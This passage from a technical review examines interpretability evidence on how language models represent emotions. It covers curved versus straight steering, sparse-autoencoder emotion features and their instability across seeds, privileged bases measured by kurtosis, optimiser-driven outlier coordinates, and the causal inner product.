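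These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Six points have only 15 distances between them, and a simple split between happiness and the negative emotions would determine many of those. For a set of six arbitrary concepts, the correlation between the two maps was still 0.71. The activation map also reflected position in the story, which could affect the layout if happy sentences tend to come at the end.

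The study is weak evidence for curvature in particular. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a blog post by the interpretability company Goodfire about the study, describes emotions as lying along a "curved structure" in activation space. But UMAP can bend a flat arrangement, so a curve on its map may not exist in the activations. On the ratings map, surprise connects happiness to the negative emotions, much as neutral does on the V. However, the six emotions include no neutral or calm state that could distinguish a V from a circle.

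### What a curved path adds

Bigelow and colleagues steered only with straight vectors. Steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered those of happiness. Distances on the ratings map partly predicted such side effects, with a correlation of 0.65. They leave open whether following a path along the map would work better.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths in the same model for months, letters and ages as well as weekdays. They measured how much the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without steering, so lower numbers mean more natural output.

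| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The curved paths did about 2.8 times better on average. Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight line uses only its two ends. The experiment also steered close to the output, at layer 28. The benefit may not extend to emotions, or to earlier layers, given the abrupt steps that Gupta and colleagues found at layer 2.

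Choi and Weber tried something similar for joy and anger in LLaMA-3-70B. They compared the direct vector between the two emotions with a "neutral-first" combination of two vectors, one to neutral and one from neutral to the target. Three people rated 20 sentences from each condition on scales from 1 to 10, without knowing which condition each came from.

| Steering | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
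| Towards joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards joy, neutral first | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards anger, neutral first | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering towards anger produced garbled profanity, whether directly or through neutral. Going through neutral raised the share of recognisable words from 46% to 53%, but the sentences were no more coherent, and Choi and Weber call the result inconclusive. The method may not have followed a curve, because adding two vectors at the same layer has the same effect as adding their sum, which is also a push in a straight line.

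### What "approximately linear" permits

A V-shaped layout of emotions is compatible with valence and arousal being linear directions. If the V lies in a plane, two straight axes describe every point on it exactly. The emotions' positions form a bent shape, so no single straight line passes through all of them.

A straight direction can also approximate a curve well over short distances. On a circle with a radius of 1, the straight line between two points 30° apart is never more than about 0.034 from the arc. The line between opposite points passes through the centre, a full radius from the circle. On a V, a straight line between two points leaves the shape only if the points are on different arms.

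Choi and Weber's other results are consistent with this. When a model mislabelled a comment, the activation tended to lie closer to the straight boundary between the correct emotion and the one the model chose. A second classifier used these distances to predict whether the model's label was right. Its accuracy was 77.6% for Gemma, compared with 69.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. The gain was smaller for Mistral, at 85.7% compared with 82.2%.

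Full-strength steering can succeed whether the layout is straight or curved, because the difference between the average activations for anger and joy leads from one average to the other whatever lies between them. Half-strength steering would be more informative. If the emotions lie on a straight line through neutral, moving halfway from the anger average to the joy average should produce neutral text. If they form a V, the halfway point is high between the two arms, so the text should still express high arousal but be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

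## What sparse autoencoders find

Unlike a probe, which is used to find an emotion the researcher has already named, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels. Researchers then check which of these directions, called features, respond to emotion. They have found features for fear, anger and other emotions, and switching them off changes a model's answers. But these features may not be the model's natural emotion axes, because SAE training rewards descriptions that use few directions at a time. This can split a continuous space of emotions into separate features, and a second training run may split it differently.

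### How a dictionary describes an activation

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two parts of an SAE as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses the list to build x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

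‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. S(f) is usually the sum of the strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training holds every column at length 1, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the strengths small and the columns long. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

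In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 activations, which have 768 numbers each. The SAEs represented each token with 64 features, and their reconstructions explained 89% of the variance.

A dictionary like this can describe the same vector in more than one way, so it isn't strictly a basis, which gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates. For example, in a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the second description has the lower penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE as a way to find "the" unique feature basis.

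Because feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, a single feature normally covers only one side of an axis. A valence axis, with joy on the positive side and sadness on the negative side, therefore normally needs two features. We would expect to find separate "happy" and "sad" features whether the model represents these emotions as opposite ends of one axis or as two distinct categories.

### When sparsity can choose axes

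For some data, a sparsity penalty can single out particular axes. The absolute values of the coordinates of the vector (1, 0) sum to 1. If the axes are rotated by 45°, each coordinate has an absolute value of about 0.71, and the sum rises to about 1.41. If every activation lay along one of two perpendicular lines, the sum would be smallest on axes that followed those lines, so the penalty would favor those axes.

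When points are spread evenly around a unit circle, an L1 sparsity penalty, which sums the absolute values of the coordinates, has the same average for every pair of perpendicular axes through the center. A point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Each coordinate has an average absolute value of 2/π, so the penalty averages 4/π, or about 1.27. Rotating the axes only changes where θ is measured from, which doesn't affect the average.

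Russell's map is close to this case. For the six words in the first section's table, the absolute coordinates sum to 1.23 on average when the axes are pleasure and arousal, and to 1.26 when those axes are rotated by 45°. "Happy", "tense" and "tired" are sparser on the original axes, while "excited", "sad" and "calm" are sparser on the rotated ones.

If the spread is uneven, some axes could give a lower average sum than others. For an ellipse with the proportions of Gemma-2-27B's emotion vectors, about 1.4 to 1, the average sum is only 1.4% lower on the principal axes than on axes at 45° to them. The difference may be larger or smaller for an SAE, because it trains on single tokens of ordinary text rather than on averages for 171 emotions.

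So far the comparison has been between pairs of axes, but a dictionary can have more directions than that. With n evenly spaced directions, any point on the circle is a sum of its two nearest ones, and the strengths add up on average to (n/π) tan(π/n):

| Directions | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|
| 4 (two axes, each with a positive and a negative half) | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

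More directions always lower the sum, so the penalty favors a dictionary that "tiles" the circle, with each feature covering an arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this when they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The sum depends on the number of directions but not on where the first one points, so the tiles can start at any angle. For an SAE trained on a perfect circle of emotions, the penalty would be the same wherever the boundary between, say, excitement and joy fell.

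But the SAEs did not tile when Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2. Emotions vary in intensity, from irritation to rage, so a plane of emotions may resemble this case more than the perfect circle. The researchers leave open which case is more typical of real models.

### Emotion features in language models

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, searched for emotion features in existing SAEs for seven Gemma and Llama models. They used 9,870 texts with self-reported emotion labels and asked each model which emotion a text implied. The possible answers were anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. Their procedure had four steps:

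1. For each emotion, they kept the features that were most active on its texts, reading the activation at the last token of the prompt.
2. They switched off each feature and measured how much this changed the model's score for every emotion word.
3. They kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions.
4. They ranked these by effect and kept the smallest set after which switching off more features made little further difference.

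This left 251 features per model on average, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion. Fear had the fewest features and the strongest effect per feature, while disgust had many weak ones. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off an emotion's features changed fewer than 20% of the model's correct answers when done in the earliest relevant layers, and around 80% when done in the final layers.

The sets overlapped slightly. Shu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The highest average was 0.12, for anger and disgust. For comparison, two sets of ten features that share two have an index of 0.11. The average strengths of the anger and disgust features were also correlated across texts, at 0.48.

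This is good evidence that models have features that affect particular emotion answers, but the procedure was likely to find categories. The third step scores each feature by its normalised entropy:

H = −(sum of p_e log p_e) / log 6

Here p_e is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on emotion e. A feature that affects one emotion scores 0, and one that affects all six equally scores 1. A feature for unpleasantness in general, with equal effects on anger, sadness, fear and disgust, would score log 4 / log 6 = 0.77. Keeping only the low-scoring group could therefore remove the features that represent valence.

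The last token is also where the model is about to produce its answer, so features there may partly represent the word "fear" rather than the concept, and words are discrete even if emotions aren't. If they do, that could be one reason why switching off features had the largest effect in the final layers.

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a more continuous structure across 26 emotions in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each emotion, they took up to ten closely associated words and collected all the features those words activated. Words for the same emotion tended to cluster, but the clusters overlapped and had diffuse boundaries. In a three-dimensional map of 9,215 English words, all three dimensions correlated significantly with both valence and arousal.

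The correlations are weaker evidence than they sound. Wu and colleagues gave the mapping method the emotion labels, and a map that separates joy words from grief words will also separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones. With so many words, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant. The English emotion space also had 8,249 features, about half of Gemma's 16,000-feature dictionary, so many of them presumably represent something other than emotion.

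### Twelve disjoint emotions in Gemma 3 1B

*LLM Emotions*, a write-up of one person's much smaller project on Gemma 3 1B, makes the boldest claim. It reports separate clusters of features for 12 emotions, as well as valence and arousal axes that can be used to steer the model. The SAE had 2,304 features, with 32 active per token, and was trained on 14,252 tokens from 24 stories that Gemma wrote, two for each emotion.

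When the project compared the 12 emotions using all the features, they looked nearly identical, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. It then compared them using only the features exclusive to each emotion, and every cosine between different emotions was exactly zero. This selection guarantees zeros because no two emotions share a feature. For example, if one emotion's list is (2, 0) and another's is (0, 3), the products of their matching entries are all zero, so the cosine is zero too. The same zeros would appear even if the model represented emotions on a smooth circle.

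The exclusive features may not represent emotions. With only two stories per emotion, a lighthouse feature would count as a fear feature if a lighthouse appeared only in a fear story. The dictionary was also trained on only about six tokens per feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on a billion tokens, about 70,000 times the total for this dictionary.

The match with Russell's circumplex came from ordinary PCA on the average activations for the 12 emotions, not from the SAE. PC1 explained 36.0% of the variance and PC2 19.3%, and all 12 emotions fell in the expected quadrants. With only 12 averages, any two components would explain 18% of the variance if it were spread evenly. The result agrees with the larger studies, but the content of the 24 stories could have strongly affected it.

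The steering test added the valence direction to the activations while the model wrote. Going from positive to strongly negative steering changed the activations' cosine with the valence axis from 0.11 to −0.20, while their cosine with the arousal axis stayed between −0.12 and −0.19. Much of this follows from the two axes being perpendicular. Ratings of the text by people who didn't know how the model was steered would be a better test.

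One result also looks like a measurement problem. Removing the valence component should give a valence cosine of zero, but it gave 0.73, higher than any positive steering did. The project's explanation is a hidden negative bias in neutral text. A simpler possible explanation is that the removal and the measurement used different reference points, for instance if only one subtracted the average activation.

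### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed used in training, which suggests that they aren't simply the model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximise average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other run.

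*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute this greater stability to smaller dictionaries and to the use of ReLU with a sparsity penalty, which they also found more stable than TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the starting weights, and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The table gives the share of features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and the share that reappeared in at most 5%, for several kinds of SAE. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that learns a separate threshold for each feature.

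| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Almost always | Almost never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions. More training improved stability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These results are more reassuring than those of Paulo and Belrose, though the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

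The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions almost every time. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs much better than chance.

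Similarly, an SAE might reliably find the plane containing valence and arousal, but not any particular axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, and that not all unstable features necessarily arise that way.

Even an emotion feature that is stable across runs wouldn't show that sparsity singles out valence and arousal, because the usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is too loose. Two directions 45° apart have a cosine of 0.707, so they would count as the same feature, as would Russell's pleasure and excitement axes. A cosine of 0.7 is a close match in thousands of dimensions, but within a plane it allows the entire rotation in dispute. A proper test would report the angles of the emotion features in each run.

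Readable labels can't replace these checks. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A similar worry applies to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned features, lists a transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B with the label "emotions", but another language model wrote that label.

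### Larger dictionaries

The features an SAE finds also depend on its dictionary size. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared GPT-2 SAEs ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

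Besides capturing more features, larger SAEs can learn directions that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It had 2,304 directions, used about four to reconstruct each original one, and explained 55% of the variance. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

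They explain the combinations with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, using two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and use one at a time. The larger dictionary's descriptions are sparser, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

The same thing could happen to valence and arousal. A dictionary with features for pleasant, unpleasant, activated and calm can describe distress as unpleasant plus activated, while one with features for excitement, distress, depression and contentment can describe it with a single feature. For distress at valence −1 and arousal 1, the feature strengths sum to 2 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second. If most emotional text combined a clear valence with a clear level of arousal, sparsity would favour the second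 dictionary, even if the model computed with the features in the first.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. For steering, a feature may only need to have the desired effect, whether or not another run would find it. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) uses SAE features to steer language models and agents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, by Du, Shi and colleagues, uses them to control the emotion of synthetic speech.

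### Separate features for fear and anger

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs divide concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and years. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of features is active for every value of the concept, and their strengths vary smoothly.
- **Shattering.** Each feature covers its own region, and few are active together.
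- **Dilution.** Many features with overlapping regions share the work, and no small group is enough.

For emotions, capture would produce a few features that are active on all emotional text, with strengths that depend on valence and arousal. Shattering would instead produce features that look like a list of emotion categories.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. To reconstruct a concept well, the SAEs needed many more features than the concept had dimensions. Individual features still responded to limited ranges. When the concept was calendar years, some features tracked the decade, while others responded to the final digit, so they became active once every ten years. Steering with one such feature may work poorly because it can push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

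They also tried to identify which features belonged to the same concept. Comparing the features' directions did not reveal this, because features for neighbouring regions can point in quite different directions. They had more success with patterns of joint activity, fitting a model that gives each pair of features a coupling after allowing for how often each is active by itself. A positive coupling means two features tend to be active together, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Grouping features with strong couplings of either sign recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels.

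Applying this method to emotions could show that the fear and anger features belong to one family, but not whether that family is continuous, because features for separate categories exclude each other just as features for neighbouring parts of a continuum do. The same problem arises with days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues found features in Llama 3.1 8B that are selective for single days, and they interpret each as covering part of a continuous loop. But these features also fit the account of Gupta and colleagues, who studied the same model and found seven separate clusters with nothing meaningful between them.

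Fear and anger are close together in the plane of valence and arousal, so separate features that reliably distinguish them probably use information from outside that plane. This is consistent with the plane leaving out 60% of the variance in Claude and Gemma. But extra dimensions don't imply separate categories, because a space with eight dimensions can be as continuous as one with two.

The subtypes that Shu and colleagues found are similarly ambiguous. In some models, the disgust features divided into one group for contamination and another for offences against social norms, and in larger models these groups divided further. The groups could be distinct concepts or just divisions of a continuous range of disgust. To find out which, researchers would need to examine the model's activations, before the SAE encodes them, on texts that move in small steps from spoiled food to moral outrage.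 A gap between two groups of activations would support distinct concepts, while an even spread would mean that the boundary came from the SAE.

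## Whether a layer has a privileged basis or metric

A sparse autoencoder imposes its own axes on an activation, so it can't show whether the model has preferred axes. Nothing in a transformer's design favors one set of axes for the residual stream over a rotated copy, but trained models have a few coordinates with enormous values. The training algorithm seems to cause much of this, and the values seem to affect the activation's overall scale more than its content. Lengths and angles also depend on the choice of metric, and the usual dot product is only one option.

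Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) say in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a space has no privileged basis if there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful or special in any other way.

### Why a rotation leaves the output unchanged

Each block of a transformer reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If f stands for whatever the block does in between, then

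x_next = x + W_out f(W_in x)

Let R be a rotation matrix. Its transpose Rᵀ rotates back, so RᵀR leaves every vector as it was. Now rotate every activation and adjust the matrices to match:

x′ = Rx, W_in′ = W_in Rᵀ, W_out′ = R W_out

The block receives the same input as before, because

W_in′ x′ = W_in RᵀR x = W_in x

It therefore computes the same result and writes a rotated copy of it:

x′_next = Rx + R W_out f(W_in x) = R x_next

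The same argument applies to every later block. Finally, the unembedding matrix U, which turns activations into a score for each token, becomes URᵀ and gives the same scores. The two models therefore behave identically, although their residual stream activations differ. If coordinate 7 tracked fear in the original, a mixture of many coordinates would track it in the copy.

Normalisation complicates this. Most current models apply RMSNorm before each block:

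RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x)

RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared coordinate. A rotation preserves length, so it preserves RMS(x). But each coordinate has its own learned gain gᵢ, which doesn't rotate with the activation. For x = (3, 4) and gains of 1 and 3, RMSNorm gives (0.85, 3.39). If we first rotate x by 90° to (−4, 3), apply RMSNorm with the same gains and rotate back, we get (2.55, 1.13).

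Folding the gains into the next matrix before rotating solves this problem. Multiplying by the gains and then by W_in is the same as multiplying by the single matrix W_in diag(g), where diag(g) has the gains on its diagonal. This leaves only the division by RMS(x) outside the matrices. LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, a linear step that one can fold in too.

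With normalisation, the exact symmetry covers only rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale. Elhage and colleagues state it for any full-rank linear transformation, but stretching one axis changes RMS(x) by a different factor for each token, which fixed matrices can't undo.

### Why neurons are different

Inside a feed-forward block, the model applies a nonlinear function separately to each number, or neuron, so the choice of axes matters. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so no adjustment of the surrounding matrices can compensate for a general rotation of the neurons.

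A privileged axis can still be hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. The architecture gives a reason to examine neurons individually, but it doesn't guarantee that one of them will represent fear.

### The kurtosis test

Researchers found that the same few coordinates of the residual stream had extreme values on many inputs. If the symmetry alone determined how features were oriented, a large feature would almost always be spread over many of the d coordinates, with each receiving about 1/√d of its size. *BERT Busters* (2021) had already reported that disabling a few dimensions with extreme values, less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, significantly disrupted its performance.

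Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, which is large when a few values are far from the rest. They treated the d coordinates of one token's activation as a sample of d numbers:

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − x̄)²)²

Here x̄ is the average coordinate. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions look like independent draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a sum of features in random directions do too. A higher kurtosis indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features' strengths could follow a bell curve.

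Suppose that 999 coordinates come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one more is 20. The kurtosis is about 83. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all 1,000 coordinates, at roughly 0.6 each, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

The experiment used a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had values beyond ±6. The kurtosis was far above 3, and rotating the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

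Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Normalisation gains.** They trained a model with a single gain for all coordinates. The extreme values remained and were, if anything, slightly more extreme.
- **Rounding errors.** They rotated the weights of a trained model as in the derivation above. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, changed less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.
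- **Shared axes.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. With one shared rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but appeared in the axes that the blocks used. With a different rotation at every read and write, they almost disappeared there too.

The rotated models performed as well as the original, so transformers don't need the standard axes to work. Something in training nevertheless favours them.

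### The role of the optimiser

The main suspected cause was Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a model's weights. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the same amount. A gradient of (4, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (4.12, 0), the step follows the gradient exactly. The two steps are 31° apart, although only the axes have changed. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient in both cases.

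Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues tested whether it was by training 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different optimisers. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients at random, applies Adam's rule and rotates the result back. Most of their runs used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

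| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared | modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one shared | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | one shared | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 381 | 26.7 |
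| OrthoAdam | one shared | ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long, so their perplexities aren't comparable with those of the other models. RMSProp scales each weight's step in much the same way as Adam, and it also produced high kurtosis.

The last two rows suggest that Adam isn't the only cause of outliers. Separate gains for each coordinate brought the outliers back even with OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues still found outliers after removing those gains while keeping Adam, so the gains aren't necessary for outliers, but they may still contribute. Ordinary softmax also brought outliers back, though mostly at the first token. In longer-trained models of the same size with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, Kaul and colleagues found an average kurtosis of 446 at the first token and 20 elsewhere.

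*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these remedies in a 1.4-billion-parameter model: a single gain, a learned projection of the embeddings and the Muon optimiser. The kurtosis stayed close to that of a bell curve. Muon adjusts a weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) relates Muon's updates to the ordinary length of vectors, which rotation doesn't change.

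Changing the optimiser during fine-tuning has less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon at this stage. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks, Adam gave slightly lower values on two, and the other two were nearly tied.

### What the extreme coordinates do

*S2D* (2026) treats the extreme values as unnecessary side effects of optimisation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue instead that they serve to control the size of all the other values when RMSNorm divides by RMS(x).

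Suppose 999 coordinates have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100. RMS(x) is about 3.3, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.3 and the large one to about 30. The large coordinate's learned gain can then shrink it much further. In one model, Qiu and colleagues found a persistent outlier at coordinate 304, where the gain fell as low as 0.004, which would reduce the 30 in this example to 0.12.

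They also tried to prevent the extreme values during training. Capping activations at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. But when they added a small learned gate after each normalisation in a model with gated attention, which gave the model another way to adjust scale, its largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and its loss improved slightly.

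The two views can be reconciled, because a model may need some way to adjust the scale of its activations without needing a particular coordinate for it. RMS(x) depends only on the length of x, so a large component in any direction would work. The optimiser and the separate gains could explain why training puts this component on a single coordinate. This explanation would also fit the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, which performed normally without coordinate outliers in the residual stream.

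### Emotions and single coordinates

Extreme coordinates can distort comparisons between raw activations. If two activations share a value of 100 on one coordinate and have unrelated values of size 1 on 1,000 others, their cosine similarity is about 0.91.

Emotion vectors avoid much of this problem. Subtracting the average over all emotions cancels any coordinate that has the same value for every emotion. The Claude recipe also starts at the 50th token, so it excludes the first token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that many of the most extreme values occur at that first token. Some distortion could remain, because *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur in training text. If stories about grief used rarer words than stories about joy, an outlier dimension might differ between the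 two averages.

There is better reason to look for emotions in single neurons. Hollowell cites two 2025 studies, by Lee and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, that identified emotion-selective neurons or circuits and tested their effects. "Neuron" normally means a unit inside a feed-forward block, where the architecture privileges the axes. But a fear neuron wouldn't create a fear coordinate in the residual stream, because an active neuron adds its column of W_out to the stream, and that column can have nonzero values in every coordinate.

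The kurtosis test could show whether emotion vectors line up with the residual stream's own coordinates. Hollowell has released all 171 vectors for Gemma-2-27B, so the calculation doesn't require running the model. With 4,608 coordinates, a random direction would have a kurtosis of 3, give or take about 0.07, and its largest coordinate would typically hold 0.3% of its squared length. A much higher kurtosis would be evidence of alignment, but not necessarily of an emotion coordinate, because the usual outlier coordinates could also raise it. Ruling them out would also require the kurtosis of difference vectors between random groups of stories.

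### How a change of metric changes angles

Rotations preserve every angle, so the symmetry described so far is no threat to cosine similarities. Stretching an axis is. Here are the toy vectors for joy, (4, 3), and distress, (−3, 4), with three scales for the first axis:

| First axis | Joy | Distress | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | (2, 3) | (−1.5, 4) | 0.58 | 54° |
| Unchanged | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 0 | 90° |
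| Doubled | (8, 3) | (−6, 4) | −0.58 | 126° |

Joy and distress can be similar, unrelated or partly opposed, depending on the scale. The shape changes too. All four emotions in the toy model are on a circle of radius 5. After doubling, they are on the ellipse

x²/100 + y²/25 = 1

which is twice as wide as it is high.

One can keep the vectors fixed and change the metric instead. A general inner product is

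⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The usual dot product has the identity matrix as M. Doubling the first axis has the same effect on angles as using a matrix M with 4 and 1 on its diagonal.

RMSNorm gives some reason to treat the Euclidean metric as privileged, since it rescales each activation according to its Euclidean length. But that length is one number per token, and it doesn't determine which differences between activations matter to the next block. In the model that Qiu and colleagues studied, two activations of equal length that differed by 100 along coordinate 304 would differ by only 0.4 after the smallest gain was applied, leaving aside the division by RMS(x). The matrix W_in then changes the distances again, so each block in effect has its own metric.

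### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a metric based on meaning in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They start from the last step of a language model, where the score for a word is the dot product of the final activation λ and the word's unembedding vector γ. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace the vectors with

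γ′ = Aγ and λ′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ

and every score λ·γ stays the same. The model's output therefore can't tell us which angles between word vectors are the right ones.

Their solution is to require that "causally separable" concepts be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. For example, one can change a word from male to female without changing its language. Under further assumptions, they arrive at the causal inner product

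⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. This gives less weight to directions in which word vectors vary a lot. If they had a variance of 4 along the first axis of the toy model and 1 along the second, with no correlation, the causal inner product would give joy and distress a cosine of 0.58, as in the "halved" row.

The metric also connects two vectors that represent the same concept. One is in unembedding space and distinguishes words such as "king" and "queen". The other is in activation space and changes the probability of those words when added to an activation. Multiplying the unembedding vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the activation vector. With the ordinary dot product, the two can point in different directions.

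For emotions, the reasoning can become circular. If one assumes that valence and arousal are separable and picks a metric that makes separable concepts perpendicular, they will be perpendicular by construction. A fairer test would estimate Cov(γ) from the whole vocabulary and then measure the angle between valence and arousal. This test would still apply most directly to the final activation, while the main emotion vectors come from about two-thirds of the way through a model.

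### A cosine close to zero

*Emotion Geometry in LLMs* (Camporese) reports that the valence and arousal directions in Qwen3-8B are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.079. Camporese found both directions at layer 19 by difference of means. The experiment used 120 short prompts, 24 of them neutral controls.

That looks like the right angle in Russell's map, but unrelated directions would look much the same. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of

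1/√4096 = 0.016

The measured cosine is about five times this random value, so the two directions are, if anything, slightly less perpendicular than random directions.

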